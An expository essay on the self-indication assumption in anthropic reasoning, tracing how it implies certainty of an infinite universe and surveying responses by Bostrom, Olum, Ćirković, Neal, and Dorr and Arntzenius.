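# The self-indication assumption and infinite universes

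## What the self-indication assumption says and why it leads to infinity

The self-indication assumption (SIA) is a rule for anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning about what people can learn from the fact that they exist and from where they find themselves. Under SIA, you multiply each hypothesis's prior probability by the number of observers in your epistemic situation that the hypothesis implies. You then renormalise, or rescale the results to add up to 1, to get the posterior probabilities. Observers are in your epistemic situation if nothing they can tell about themselves or their surroundings distinguishes them from you.

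The main rival to SIA is the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random sample from the observers who actually exist in your reference class, the set of observers from which you might have been drawn. Bostrom (2000) named both rules in *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*. If you instead apply SIA strictly and give any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers in your situation, you end up certain that you live in such a universe. You then cannot work out which infinite universe it is.

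### The coin toss

In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000), the cosmologist Ken Olum defended SIA with a thought experiment that he took from Bostrom and the philosopher John Leslie. In Olum's version, God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a room, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. The rooms are numbered 1 to 10 or 1 to 1,000, and nobody can see into another room. You know all this, and then learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

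Under SSA, heads has a probability of 1/2 until you look at your room number, because the coin is fair and you would have existed either way. Finding that you are in one of the first ten rooms is evidence for heads, because this was certain on heads and had a 10 in 1,000 chance on tails. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the chance of the evidence on that hypothesis, so even odds become 100 to 1 for heads.

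SIA weights each outcome by the number of people who would be in your situation. Before you look at your number, that is ten people on heads and a thousand on tails, so tails is a hundred times likelier. Learning your number divides the odds of tails by a hundred, so heads and tails are equally likely again.

| Probability of heads | Before you see the number | After you learn it is 10 or lower |
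|---|---|---|
| SSA | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| SIA | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Olum explained the difference with two experiments on which he expected everyone to agree. In both, you are one of a large pool of volunteers. In the first, the experimenter tosses the coin and picks ten people at random if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Finding yourself in a room is then strong evidence for tails, and SIA gives the right answers. In the second, the experimenter has decided to include you whatever happens, and the coin only determines whether nine or 999 others join you. Your presence is then no evidence about the coin, and SSA gives the right answers. Olum thought that coming into existence resembles the random draw, but Bostrom disagreed.

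SSA also needs a reference class, and its answer can depend on which one you choose. Suppose that God creates ten humans in the first ten rooms however the coin lands, and on tails also creates 990 chimpanzees in the other rooms. You are one of the humans. If your reference class includes chimpanzees, SSA gives heads a probability of 0.99, as before. If it doesn't, SSA gives 1/2. As Olum pointed out, you would need to know something about the minds of chimpanzees to answer a question about a coin, even though you already know that you are not a chimpanzee.

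Under SIA the answer is 1/2 in both cases, because the choice of reference class doesn't affect it. Bostrom and Olum present SIA as an addition to SSA. You multiply the prior by the number of observers in the reference class, r, and then by the fraction of them who are in your situation, n/r. The r cancels, which leaves the prior multiplied by n, the number of observers in your situation.

### Cancelling the doomsday argument

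People first proposed SIA as an answer to the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter and Leslie developed by applying the logic of SSA to the human race. By Olum's figures, about 60 billion people have lived so far. Suppose humanity has only two possible futures. In one, it dies out soon, after a total of 200 billion people have lived. In the other, it lasts longer, and the total is 200 trillion. Suppose also that you give early extinction only a 10% chance.

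Your chance of having your birth rank, around 60 billion, is one in 200 billion if the history is short and one in 200 trillion if it is long, so your rank is a thousand times more likely in the short history. Learning your rank therefore raises the odds of early extinction from 1:9 to 1,000:9, and the probability from 10% to 99%, even though you have learned nothing about wars or asteroids.

SIA supplies a factor that pulls in the opposite direction. If N is the total number of people on a hypothesis, then

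posterior ∝ prior × N × (1/N) = prior,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The N comes from SIA, since a longer history contains more people whom you might be. The 1/N comes from your birth rank. The 10% stays at 10%.

Bostrom credits Dennis Dieks with the first use of this idea, though a rather opaque one, in 1992, and Kopf, Krtouš and Page with the exact cancellation, in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994). Their analogy is two roads, one with few houses and one with many. A house picked at random from both roads is probably on the road with many. If you learn that it is, say, the fifth house from the north end, the two roads become equally likely, because each has exactly one house in that position.

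Kopf and colleagues accepted that you must still make the doomsday correction if you start with probabilities for histories in which you exist, so they did not claim to have proved the doomsday argument wrong. They argued that it is more basic to start with probabilities for histories without assuming that you exist in them, and those probabilities stay unchanged. Leslie had already objected that this way of thinking treats us as if we had once been immaterial souls, whose chances of getting a body rose with the number of bodies available.

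SIA also gives an answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) introduced to philosophers. Researchers put you to sleep and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake you once, on Monday. On tails they wake you on Monday and again on Tuesday, after a drug has erased your memory of the first waking. When you wake, how likely is heads? One answer is 1/2, because you always knew that you would wake and have learned nothing new. Elga argued for 1/3. If you learned that the coin had landed tails, you would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so the two tails wakings are equally likely. If you learned that it was Monday, heads would have a probability of 1/2, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin after the Monday waking. The heads waking is therefore as likely as each of the tails wakings, which gives heads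 a probability of 1/3. SIA gives the same answer if you count wakings as observers, one on heads and two on tails. Elga's argument does not rely on SIA, so it supports SIA independently.

### The certainty result

All these cases involve finite numbers. Bostrom's formal statement of SIA requires this by giving probability zero to every hypothesis with more than some finite number of observers. This condition allowed him to "set aside the problem of infinities", which arises once it is lifted.

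Suppose you are 99% confident in a universe with 10¹² observers in your situation and give 1% to a larger universe with M of them. Under SIA the probability of the larger universe is

0.01M / (0.01M + 0.99 × 10¹²).

| M | Probability of the larger universe |
|---|---|
| 10¹² | 1% |
| 10¹⁴ | 50% |
| 10¹⁵ | 91% |
| 10¹⁸ | 99.99% |

As M grows without bound, the probability approaches 1. The limit is the same for any prior above zero, not just 1%. If you give the larger universe a prior of one in a billion, it has to be about a billion times the size of the smaller one to be equally probable, but its probability still approaches 1 as its size increases further.

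A series of ever larger finite universes might not be a safe guide to an infinite one, but the blog post *The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption* gives a direct argument. It relies on the principle that the relative probability of your being one person or another does not depend on who else exists. Suppose God rolls a 100-sided die. On 1 to 99, he creates one person, and on 100 he creates infinitely many. By the principle, you are 99 times likelier to be the lone person than to be any given member of the infinite crowd. If your probability of being the lone person is x, your probability of being each member of the crowd is x/99. These infinitely many probabilities would add up to more than 1 if x were above zero, so x must be zero.

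Each member of the crowd now also has a probability that is zero or infinitely small, yet the crowd as a whole has probability 1. This violates the ordinary rule that the probability of a whole is the sum of the probabilities of its parts, even when there are infinitely many parts.

SIA's argument for an infinite universe requires infinitely many observers in your own situation. SIA gives no extra weight to an endless universe with a single inhabited planet. But the infinite universes that cosmologists usually discuss would contain plenty of such observers. As the astronomer Milan Ćirković noted in *Is Many Likelier than Few?* (2001), if the regions of an infinite universe do not differ too much, the number of civilisations is infinite and each of them, including ours, has copies elsewhere.

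This certainty prevents ordinary learning from evidence. In the finite example with M = 10¹⁸, SIA leaves odds of about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the larger universe. If astronomers then make a measurement that favours the smaller one by a million to one, the odds shift, as they should, to about 100 to 1 in favour of the smaller universe. If M is infinite, SIA gives the smaller universe probability zero, and the same measurement leaves it at zero. Making the measurement before applying SIA does not help. Even if only one observer in a million would get a misleading reading, infinitely many observers in an infinite universe would get it, so SIA still counts infinitely many observers there.

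According to the post, a real person should still keep some doubt, because the theory of anthropic reasoning behind the result might be wrong. That doubt comes from outside SIA, though, and under SIA no measurement can increase it.

Astronomers have not ruled out a finite universe. In *The Topology of the Universe*, Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026) call it a long-standing misconception that measuring the curvature of space would settle whether space is infinite. Observations show that space is flat or nearly flat, but flat space can be finite. In the simplest example, a three-dimensional version of a torus, a traveller who goes far enough in a straight line comes back to the starting point. Searches of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, have found no definitive sign of such a shape. But according to Copi and colleagues, these searches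 exclude only some of the possible shapes and sizes of space and positions of the observer. A finite space might also hold infinitely many observers if time has no end, so this evidence only partly bears on whether their number is infinite. Even before astronomers make further observations, SIA would assign probability zero to any universe with finitely many observers.

### The comparison problem

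Even if you accept this argument that the universe is infinite, you can't determine what kind of infinite universe it is by counting observers. Consider two hypotheses on which the universe contains infinitely many galaxies. On hypothesis A every galaxy contains observers in your situation, and on hypothesis B one galaxy in a million does, with the same number of observers in each inhabited galaxy. Under SIA, you multiply the prior odds by the ratio of the numbers of these observers on the two hypotheses. Both numbers are infinite, so the ratio is undefined.

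How many more observers A has than B depends on how you compare them. If you compare equal volumes of the two universes and let both grow without limit, A has a million times as many. If you instead compare each volume of A with a volume of B that is a million times larger, the two counts stay equal as the volumes grow. Other pairings of volumes give any ratio you like. You can also match the observers one to one, first with first and second with second, which leaves nobody over on either side. SIA gives no reason to prefer one of these methods over another.

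SIA also stops giving an answer in cases that seemed settled. Suppose one toss of God's coin sets the number of rooms on every one of infinitely many planets, with ten rooms on each if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. When there was only one planet, SIA gave tails a probability of 0.99 before anyone looked at a room number, but it gives no probability when there are infinitely many.

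This problem is much worse because SIA gives finite universes zero probability. If they kept some probability, SIA could at least be applied to them. Because they have none, every remaining comparison is between infinite numbers of observers. Ćirković concluded that SIA has no predictive power once the set of observers is infinite. He thought SSA had a similar problem, since it seems equally wrong to draw conclusions from having a finite rank in an infinite set.

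### Trouble with finite universes

Excluding infinite universes from the start does not fully solve the problem. Suppose that every hypothesis implies a finite number n of observers in your situation, and that the prior for each n is proportional to 1/n². This is a valid prior because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is π²/6, so multiplying each term by 6/π² makes the total 1. The prior for n = 1 is about 61%, and larger values of n quickly become unlikely.

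SIA multiplies each of these priors by n, which leaves weights proportional to 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … is infinite, because 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. The weights therefore can't be renormalised, since that would require dividing them by a finite total.

If the population is capped at 10¹², sizes of up to a million get about half of the SIA weight, and about 6% if the cap is 10¹⁰⁰. Their share falls towards zero as the cap rises. The same is true of any other finite range, so in the limit every finite size has probability zero, although by assumption one of them is the true size.

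Stuart Armstrong points out in *SIA fears expected infinity* that SIA works only if the expected population is finite. SIA multiplies the prior probability of each population size by that size, then divides by the sum of these products, which is the expected population. The same quantity appears in the proof by Kopf and colleagues as the expected number of people in a history. A prior proportional to 1/n³ for a population of n meets the condition, since the SIA weights are then proportional to 1/n² and have a finite sum. However, the expected population after the SIA adjustment is still infinite.

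A comment under Armstrong's post suggests that priors with such long tails are hard to avoid. Under one possible hypothesis, the population is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected population, so the expectation is infinite. If you give this hypothesis any probability above zero, your overall expected population is infinite too, even if the rest of your prior gives a finite expectation. A hard upper limit on population, like the one in Bostrom's formal statement, would make the expectation finite. But it would also assign zero probability in advance to every universe above the limit, and the commenter asked what could justify that.

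## 2000 to 2003: Bostrom, Olum and Ćirković on very large and infinite populations

### Bostrom's upper limit

Bostrom knew what SIA implies about infinite universes before he included an upper limit on population in his formal statement. In *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996), he described this implication as one of Leslie's favourite objections to SIA. If people don't know their birth rank, but do know that a random process created every observer and was extremely unlikely to create infinitely many, then under SIA they must still be certain that there are infinitely many.

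Bostrom thought this a very serious problem for SIA, though not a conclusive refutation, and he considered three possible defenses. Defenders of SIA might try to discount very large shifts in probability, but he couldn't see how to do this without violating basic Bayesian principles. They might reply that infinities cause trouble elsewhere too, as in Pascal's wager, where the chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Or they might argue that we should have expected infinitely many observers all along, perhaps because every possible world is real, as the philosopher David Lewis believed.

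Two years later he discussed the problem on a mailing list with the economist Robin Hanson, who accepted that we are probably in an infinite universe if such universes are possible. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*, replied that SIA makes this certain, and split the rule into two cases. If the population has a finite upper limit, each possible population n has probability proportional to n. If it has no limit, infinity has probability 1 and every finite n has probability 0. He added in a later message that it was hard to see how any empirical evidence could change this conclusion.

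Hanson (1998) pointed out in reply that the result depends on giving infinite universes a prior above zero, and said that other evidence might influence that prior. He also thought such results were typical of probabilities about infinities and no more worrying here than elsewhere. But only a prior of exactly zero avoids the certainty result. Ordinary evidence can lower a probability towards zero without ever reaching it, and it is hard to think of an observation that would justify a prior of zero.

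In his 2000 thesis, Bostrom kept only the case with an upper limit, which was all he needed to prove that SIA cancels the doomsday argument. He gave no reason to think the real universe has such a limit.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA uses only finite numbers. He imagines that in 2100 physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, T1 and T2. The universe is finite on both, but it contains 10²⁴ observers on T1 and 10³⁶ on T2. Theoretical considerations favour neither, so the physicists plan a simple experiment that will rule one of them out. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes T2 about a trillion times more likely than T1. Bostrom found this reasoning implausible and counted it against SIA.

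Bostrom had first described another version of God's coin toss, in which heads produces a million observers and tails only one, and you know that the coin is biased ten thousand to one in favour of tails. SIA multiplies the odds of heads by a million, making heads a hundred times likelier than tails. This seemed wrong to Bostrom even in an invented case, and his presumptuous philosopher applies the same reasoning to physics.

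In the doomsday argument, your birth rank cancels the effect of SIA. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) explained in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* that the philosopher would need to know his rank among all the observers in the cosmos for this to happen. He can't work that out from his rank among humans, so the trillion-fold factor remains. We are in the same position, since we don't know how many observers lived elsewhere before us.

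Both universes in Bostrom's version of the story are finite, although some retellings replace T2 with an infinite universe. He discussed infinity separately, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic reasoning intro (notes on Bostrom)*, a summary of his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*. There he compares a finite universe with an infinite one as the "limiting case" of the same objection. SIA gives the infinite universe probability 1, but Bostrom thought the size of the universe was an open scientific question that could not be settled by "leaning back in your armchair". He also wrote in *Anthropic Bias* that if there will be infinitely many humans, it is unclear what the doomsday argument amounts to, because everyone is in some sense "infinitely early".

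### Olum's penalty on size

Olum accepted the philosopher's verdict, provided that the two theories were about equally likely before anyone counted observers. If physicists agreed on a single theory in which many universes exist, some a trillion times larger than others, everyone would expect to be in one of the large ones. Olum thought you should reason the same way when you don't know which of two theories is true. Bostrom rejected this step because he held that you can treat yourself as a random sample only from observers who actually exist.

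But Olum doubted that the two theories would have equal prior probabilities. He imagined a crank who believes that every planet has 10^(10^100) copies of itself on "other planes". Every reputable scientist thinks the theory is garbage, but the crank replies that the chance of their all being wrong is surely greater than 1 in 10^(10^100). If so, SIA makes the theory more likely than not. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to give the theory a prior probability below 1 in 10^(10^100), and Olum admitted that such "fantastic confidence" is hard to have.

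He argued that we already reason like this about money. Suppose a stranger asks you for a dollar and promises to give you $10 tomorrow. If you want to maximise your expected winnings and still refuse, you must think the chance of payment is below 10%. You would hardly put it below one in a million, since some people who make such promises are honest. Yet you would also refuse if the stranger promised $10 million, so you must put the chance of that payment below one in 10 million. To refuse such offers however large the promise, you must assign probabilities that fall at least as fast as the promised sum rises. Olum suggested that a theory of a very large universe might likewise be unlikely in proportion to the size of the universe. T2 would then start out a trillion times less likely than T1, SIA would cancel that factor, and the physicists would have to do their experiment.

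In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Ćirković found neither example convincing. He argued that to dismiss the crank, you would have to be trillions of trillions of times more confident that the crank is wrong than that ghosts don't exist. He said he would happily give the stranger the dollar if nothing else about the offer looked suspicious. Olum conceded to him that the stranger example depends too much on what we know about people who ask for money. Ćirković instead proposed a gambling machine with unknown workings, and thought you should be more willing to put in a dollar if the promised prize is a million dollars than if it is ten.

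The machine is a good answer for ordinary sums. It is less convincing for a promise of 10^(10^100) dollars, where most people would keep their dollar, and the crank's theory involves numbers of that size. Another weakness of the money analogy is that you might refuse an enormous payout, even if you thought there was some chance of getting it, because money beyond a certain point is of little use to you. Under SIA, the number of observers changes what you should believe whether or not you care about them.

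Olum applied his penalty only to finite universes, and Ćirković complained that Olum avoided the subject of infinity. Suppose that a theory's prior is proportional to 1/V, where V is the volume of the universe. The prior approaches zero as V grows without limit, so an infinite universe has a prior of zero. SIA can't raise it, because zero multiplied by infinity is undefined and no evidence can raise a prior of zero. You would be certain that the universe is finite, and no astronomical evidence could change your mind, just as none could under SIA alone. If you weaken the penalty enough to leave infinite universes any probability, however small, SIA makes you certain that the universe is infinite.

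The penalty also fails if the universe could have any finite size. If V can be 1, 2, 3 and so on, the priors are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which have an infinite sum. Applying SIA gives every size the same weight, and the sum is still infinite. A penalty of 1/V³ gives finite sums both before and after SIA, provided that the number of observers is proportional to volume. But it penalizes large universes much more than Olum intended. T2 would start out 10³⁶ times less likely than T1, and SIA would improve its odds by a factor of only 10¹². The philosopher would now tell the physicists to cancel their experiment because T1 is 10²⁴ times likelier.

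### The same size but more observers

Bostrom and Ćirković considered the philosopher's verdict close to a disproof of SIA, and they could find no good reason to treat larger universes as less likely from the start. The obvious candidate is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories. But scientists use it against extra assumptions, unrelated mechanisms and adjustable parameters, and they don't generally object to a theory because it implies a vast number of electrons. Cosmologists show no preference for small universes either, and Bostrom and Ćirković believed that most of them probably thought the cosmos was infinite. In any case, theoretical considerations in the story favour neither T1 nor T2, so to object that the larger universe must start out less likely, Olum would have to show that such a situation is impossible.

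They then wrote a sequel in which a penalty on size makes no difference. By 2200, physicists have replaced T1 and T2 with T3 and T4, which are equally well supported. The universe is the same size on both theories, but the density of observers is a trillion times greater on T4. Nobody can see the difference directly, because civilisations are so rare on either theory that we would almost certainly find no others within sight. But the universe is so large that it contains many quintillions of them even on T3. The same philosopher announces that the probability of T3 is one in a trillion.

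This time the physicists offer him a bet. They will pay him $1,000 if their experiment favours T4, and he will pay them $10,000 if it favours T3. He accepts and loses. The experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a misleading result, so its outcome multiplies the odds of T3 by about a million. He started at a trillion to one against T3, so he is still at a million to one against it, and he gladly accepts the same bet on a repeat of the experiment. In their view he is "making a fool of himself".

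By the same arithmetic, a second result in favour of T3 would make the odds even, and a third would make them a million to one in favour of T3. He needs a lot of evidence to change his mind, but he can change it, unlike someone who is certain that the universe is infinite.

The bet is less damaging to SIA than it looks. The philosopher loses because Bostrom and Ćirković chose that ending. By his own reckoning, he had about a one-in-a-million chance of losing, almost all of it from the possibility of a misleading result. If equally many universes of each kind existed, about a million philosophers would win such a bet for every one who lost. Olum had made the same comparison earlier, and it persuades only people who already agree that possible observers count in the same way as actual ones. The sequel does show that a penalty on size can't protect SIA from the original objection.

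A penalty on the number of observers would cover both stories. But if you divide each prior by the number of observers, SIA multiplies it by the same number and restores the original prior. SIA then has no effect, and the doomsday argument, which it was supposed to cancel, returns. Bostrom and Ćirković concluded that "SIA is a blind alley".

Differences in density also arise in real astronomy. Leslie had used a theory by the astronomer L. S. Marochnik on which planets form only at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy, where stars orbit at the same rate as the spiral arms. The Sun is near that distance, and Leslie thought this should count strongly in the theory's favour. Under SIA, a rival theory with planets everywhere starts with a much higher probability because it implies many more observers, so discovering the Sun's position only brings the two theories back to equal probability.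 Olum found this "quite counterintuitive" but accepted it, because both theories imply the same number of civilisations in our position. Ćirković objected that Olum's only reason to treat Marochnik's theory as unlikely in advance was SIA itself. In the case of T3 and T4, no discovery about our position would make the theories equally probable, since T4 implies a trillion times as many observers who see exactly what we see.

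### Ćirković's version with density

If the universe of T3 and T4 is infinite instead of merely vast, the philosopher has no argument, because both theories imply infinitely many observers. Ćirković noticed this difficulty in 2001, two years before the sequel appeared. He stated that SIA rules out every finite universe as soon as one satisfactory theory implies an infinite one. He didn't think Bostrom's upper limit could simply be assumed, because a series of larger and larger universes ought to lead towards the infinite case.

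The comparison problem also created a difficulty for critics of SIA. Ćirković thought the observations of the time suggested that the universe is infinite. If it is, a defender of SIA could dismiss the story of T1 and T2 as irrelevant to our universe. Ćirković therefore looked for a version of the story that would still work in an infinite universe.

He first distinguished the number of observers from the size of the universe. One universe might be ten times as wide as the region we can observe and full of galaxies, while another is a thousand times as wide as that region but has galaxies in only a millionth of its volume. Both have the same volume of space with galaxies, so if observers live only there, SIA should favour neither. Weighting by size would instead favour the wider universe by a million to one, because its total volume is a million times greater.

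In Ćirković's final version, the theories differ in the present density of observers. One theory has 10²⁴ observers per cubic megaparsec (a cube about 3.3 million light years on each side), and the other has 10³⁶. He compared the theories only within our particle horizon, the boundary of the region from which light has had time to reach us. The number of observers inside it is finite even if space is infinite, so you can compare a finite universe with an infinite one without knowing what lies beyond the horizon.

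This also makes the philosopher's claim easier to check. Even if 10³⁶ were the total within our horizon rather than the number in each cubic megaparsec, it would mean about 10²⁵ observers per galaxy. Ćirković estimated that there would be at least 10¹⁵ in each habitable planetary system of our galaxy, which he considered wildly implausible. He also argued that physics limits the density, because observers need energy to process information and any region has a limited supply. If he was right, the factor by which SIA favours a denser universe is also limited, so it can't lead to certainty as the total number of observers does.

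Ćirković went further and argued that we should expect fewer observers, not more, within a fixed volume, partly because we see no trace of advanced civilisations. But this is ordinary evidence about the density of observers, so the philosopher can accept it and still apply SIA to whichever theories fit what we see.

Counting by density avoids certainty about infinity, but the resulting rule is no longer SIA. In the original story, observers are equally dense on T1 and T2, and the universe is larger on T2. The density rule therefore favours neither theory, whereas Olum held that T2 was a trillion times likelier if the priors were equal. The rule also gives no weight to the crank's copies of each planet, which are all on other planes. Many people would welcome both results, but SIA counts every observer in your situation, even those too far away for their light to have reached us.

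Ćirković himself noticed an awkward consequence of counting only nearby observers. A universe whose expansion is accelerating has an event horizon, a distance beyond which events happening now will never be visible to us. If you count only the observers within that horizon, such a universe has fewer observers than one without a horizon, other things being equal. SIA would then lead you to expect no event horizon, but observations since 1998 had convinced most cosmologists that our universe has one.

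Using the present-day density has another drawback. The number of people alive now is the same whether humanity dies out soon or lasts for millions of years, so a longer future gets no extra weight to cancel the doomsday argument. This did not trouble Ćirković, who rejected SIA, but it defeats SIA's original purpose.

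## 2002 to 2026: proposals for reasoning within infinite universes

### Why it matters who makes an observation

Ćirković avoided infinite totals by counting only the observers within our horizon. A very large universe also causes problems for ordinary evidence, whether or not you accept SIA. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom pointed out that if the universe is big enough, it is practically certain that "every possible observation is in fact made". For example, a black hole would occasionally emit a brain in exactly your present state, or a gas cloud would condense into one.

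Neal (2006) noted in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that ordinary experimental error is enough to cause the problem. If enough astronomers across the universe measure the cosmic microwave background, some of them will get convincing but false results. You therefore learn nothing from the fact that somebody got a certain result. Your measurements count as evidence only if you take into account that you made them.

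Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, illustrated this with a hotel. You and 20 friends have booked all 21 rooms. You can't remember whether you read that 20 of the rooms are red or that only one is, and you think the two equally likely. You each pick a room at random, and yours is red. "Someone is in a red room" would be true either way, so it isn't evidence for either possibility. But "I am in a red room" had a chance of 20 in 21 if most rooms are red and 1 in 21 if only one is, so it favours the mostly red hotel by 20 to 1.

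### Someone with your memories

Neal tried to reason without the word "I". In his method, you take account of everything you remember, but only as the fact that someone in the universe has those memories. In a universe of moderate size, this makes little difference, because your memories are detailed enough to single you out.

Suppose you take part in an experiment with anywhere from 1 to 20 subjects, all numbers being equally likely. Every subject tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you use only the fact that some subject got this sequence, it becomes about seven times as likely that there are 20 subjects as that there is one. The ratio is less than 20 because the sequence is so common that several subjects in a large group would probably get it. If you also use your school, your taste in music and your opinion of rice pudding, the chance that any given subject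 matches you is tiny, and 20 subjects become 20 times as likely as one. SIA gives the same answer, but Neal didn't need to assume SIA or choose a reference class.

The agreement ends when the universe is large enough to contain duplicates of you. If there are n independent regions and each has a probability p of containing someone with your memories, the probability that at least one of them does is

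1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose p is one in a million, and you started out 99% confident in a finite universe with n regions and 1% confident in an infinite one.

| Regions in the finite universe | Probability that someone there has your memories | Your new probability for the infinite universe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 91% |
| 1 million | 0.63 | 1.6% |
| 100 million | almost 1 | 1% |

SIA would make the infinite universe certain in every row. Under Neal's method, the preference for larger universes levels off as the probability that a universe contains someone like you approaches 1.

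In practice p is far smaller than one in a million. According to Dorr and Arntzenius, Neal thought that duplicates would become likely only with a population of around 10^(10^10). Neal's method therefore still enormously favours an infinite universe over one with, say, 10²⁴ observers. It moves you towards certainty with each new memory, whereas SIA makes you certain at once. If you toss a coin ten more times, for example, the chance that someone in the small universe has your memories, including the sequence you saw, falls by a factor of about a thousand. In the infinite universe that chance stays at 1, so your odds in favour of the infinite universe rise about a thousandfold, although the tosses had nothing to do with cosmology.

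Neal's method does answer the comparison problem. If two infinite universes are both sure to contain someone with your memories, their relative probability doesn't change. Unfortunately, this is true whatever you observe. Dorr and Arntzenius imagined two theories that give different values for a cosmological parameter. An experiment gives the reading 34.31 about one time in 20 on the first theory and one time in 1,000 on the second, so getting 34.31 should favour the first theory by about 50 to 1. But if the universe is so large that someone with your memories gets this reading on either theory, Neal's method leaves the odds unchanged. Dorr and Arntzenius called the result a "disastrous scepticism".

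For puzzles of this kind, Neal recommended considering only universes too small to be likely to contain duplicates. He warned that extreme thought experiments have misled philosophers before. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a being predicts your choices almost perfectly. Neal thought it could do so only by simulating your mind. You might then be the simulation, which changes what you should choose. His warning is reasonable for invented cases, but an infinite universe is a serious possibility in cosmology, and Dorr and Arntzenius called ignoring it "patently unreasonable".

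You could instead describe your experience so precisely that nobody else would share it even in an infinite universe, for example by including the exact value of some continuous quantity in your brain. Dorr and Arntzenius doubted that anyone's beliefs could track such an exact value. The evidence would also have probability zero on every theory, and the rules for learning from such evidence raise puzzles much like those about your place in an infinite universe.

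### Equal chances for infinitely many people

If you do use the fact that you made an observation, you need a probability for being each of the people who might be you. If there are infinitely many of them, equal probabilities would all have to be zero, as with the crowd in the example of God's die. Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, pointed out that these zeros don't add up to 1. Unequal probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would, but they would give one person half the total even though nothing distinguishes that person from the rest.

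Dorr and Arntzenius didn't require the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities to add up to the probability of the whole. This lets you give each person a probability of zero and still give a large group, such as everyone in a black house, a probability of 1/2. However, you still need a way to decide the group's probability.

Their example is an endless plain of black and white houses in a chessboard pattern, with one person born in each house. For the first twenty years the doors stay locked, and nobody inside can tell what colour their house is. Most people would say that a resident's house has a 1/2 chance of being black. But you can't get this answer by dividing the number of black houses by the total, because both numbers are infinite.

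If you list the houses and track what fraction are black as the list grows, the result depends on the order. If you alternate black and white houses, half are black. If you list two black houses for every white one, two thirds are. Both lists contain every house exactly once. The second uses up black houses faster, but it never runs out of them. Other orders can give any other fraction.

Dorr and Arntzenius showed that treating all orders alike conflicts with SIA. The people can be arranged in an imaginary row, endless in both directions, in which every third person lives in a black house. If the order makes no difference, you and each of the next two people in the row have the same probability of living in a black house. Exactly one of the three of you does, so each probability must be 1/3. But the same people can also be arranged so that every fourth person lives in a black house, and the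 same argument then gives 1/4. The only way to avoid the contradiction is to give the infinite plain, and every other infinite population, a probability of zero. This would make you certain that the number of observers is finite, contradicting SIA, which makes you certain that it is infinite. Dorr and Arntzenius took this as a decisive reason to give up complete impartiality between orders.

### Choosing an order

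Dorr and Arntzenius proposed taking a sphere around any point in space and finding what fraction of the observers' time inside it belongs to people in black houses. If that fraction approaches the same value as the sphere grows without limit, wherever it is centred, that value is your probability of being in a black house. On the chessboard it is 1/2. The method also requires a limit on how far people travel during their lives, because otherwise different ways of assigning them to spheres could give different answers.

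Dorr and Arntzenius prefer to count in growing spheres because that order is simpler. To get any answer except 1/2 on the chessboard, you have to make longer and longer jumps to fetch more houses of one colour. A critic could object that simplicity depends on how you measure distance, since you could invent a measure on which the jumping order also counts as a series of growing spheres. Dorr and Arntzenius reply that invented distances don't have the same standing as the distances used in physics. Scientists who prefer simple theories already have to make this distinction, because almost any theory looks simple in a language designed for it.

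Simplicity doesn't always pick out one order. Suppose a wall divides an endless road, with houses 100 metres apart to the west and 10 kilometres apart to the east. Growing spheres contain 100 western houses for every eastern one, which gives you a 99% chance of living in the west. But you could also take longer and longer stretches of road, adding the same number of houses at each end, which gives you a 50% chance. Dorr and Arntzenius recommended averaging the answers from all the simple methods, with more weight on the simpler ones. If these two methods get equal weight, the chance of living in the west is about 75%.

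The averaging affects how much you learn when the doors open. Suppose you find yourself in the sparse eastern part, and on a rival theory everyone lives that sparsely. If you count by spheres alone, your location favours the rival by about 100 to 1, which Dorr and Arntzenius thought was too much. With the average, it favours the rival by only about 4 to 1. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on the weights, for which they gave no formula. They regarded judgments of simplicity as unavoidably messy.

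Fractions of observers are harder to define in real cosmology than in the road example. In relativity, the closest counterpart of a sphere in spacetime generally contains infinitely many observers, so you can't calculate what fraction of them are of a given kind. Dorr and Arntzenius didn't expect a single natural rule to cover every infinite universe that physicists take seriously.

Their framework avoids the certainty result because it gives no extra weight to larger populations. If you give an infinite universe a prior of 1%, it stays at 1% until you have evidence against a finite one. They rejected SIA because nobody yet knows how easily intelligent life evolves. In a very large finite universe, SIA would make you confident that it evolves easily, probably even given that we have met no aliens. They also argued that SIA can't follow just from learning that you exist, because your chance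 of existing would have to be proportional to the number of observers, and no chance can exceed 1. The preference for large populations would have to be part of your priors.

They replaced SIA with a version of SSA, which brings back SSA's conclusions. Suppose a coin toss gives every one of infinitely many planets ten rooms if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Learning that your room number is 10 or lower raises the probability of heads from 50% to 99%, as it does under SSA with a single planet. If heads stands for civilisations that die out early and tails for ones that last, this is the doomsday argument in an infinite universe.

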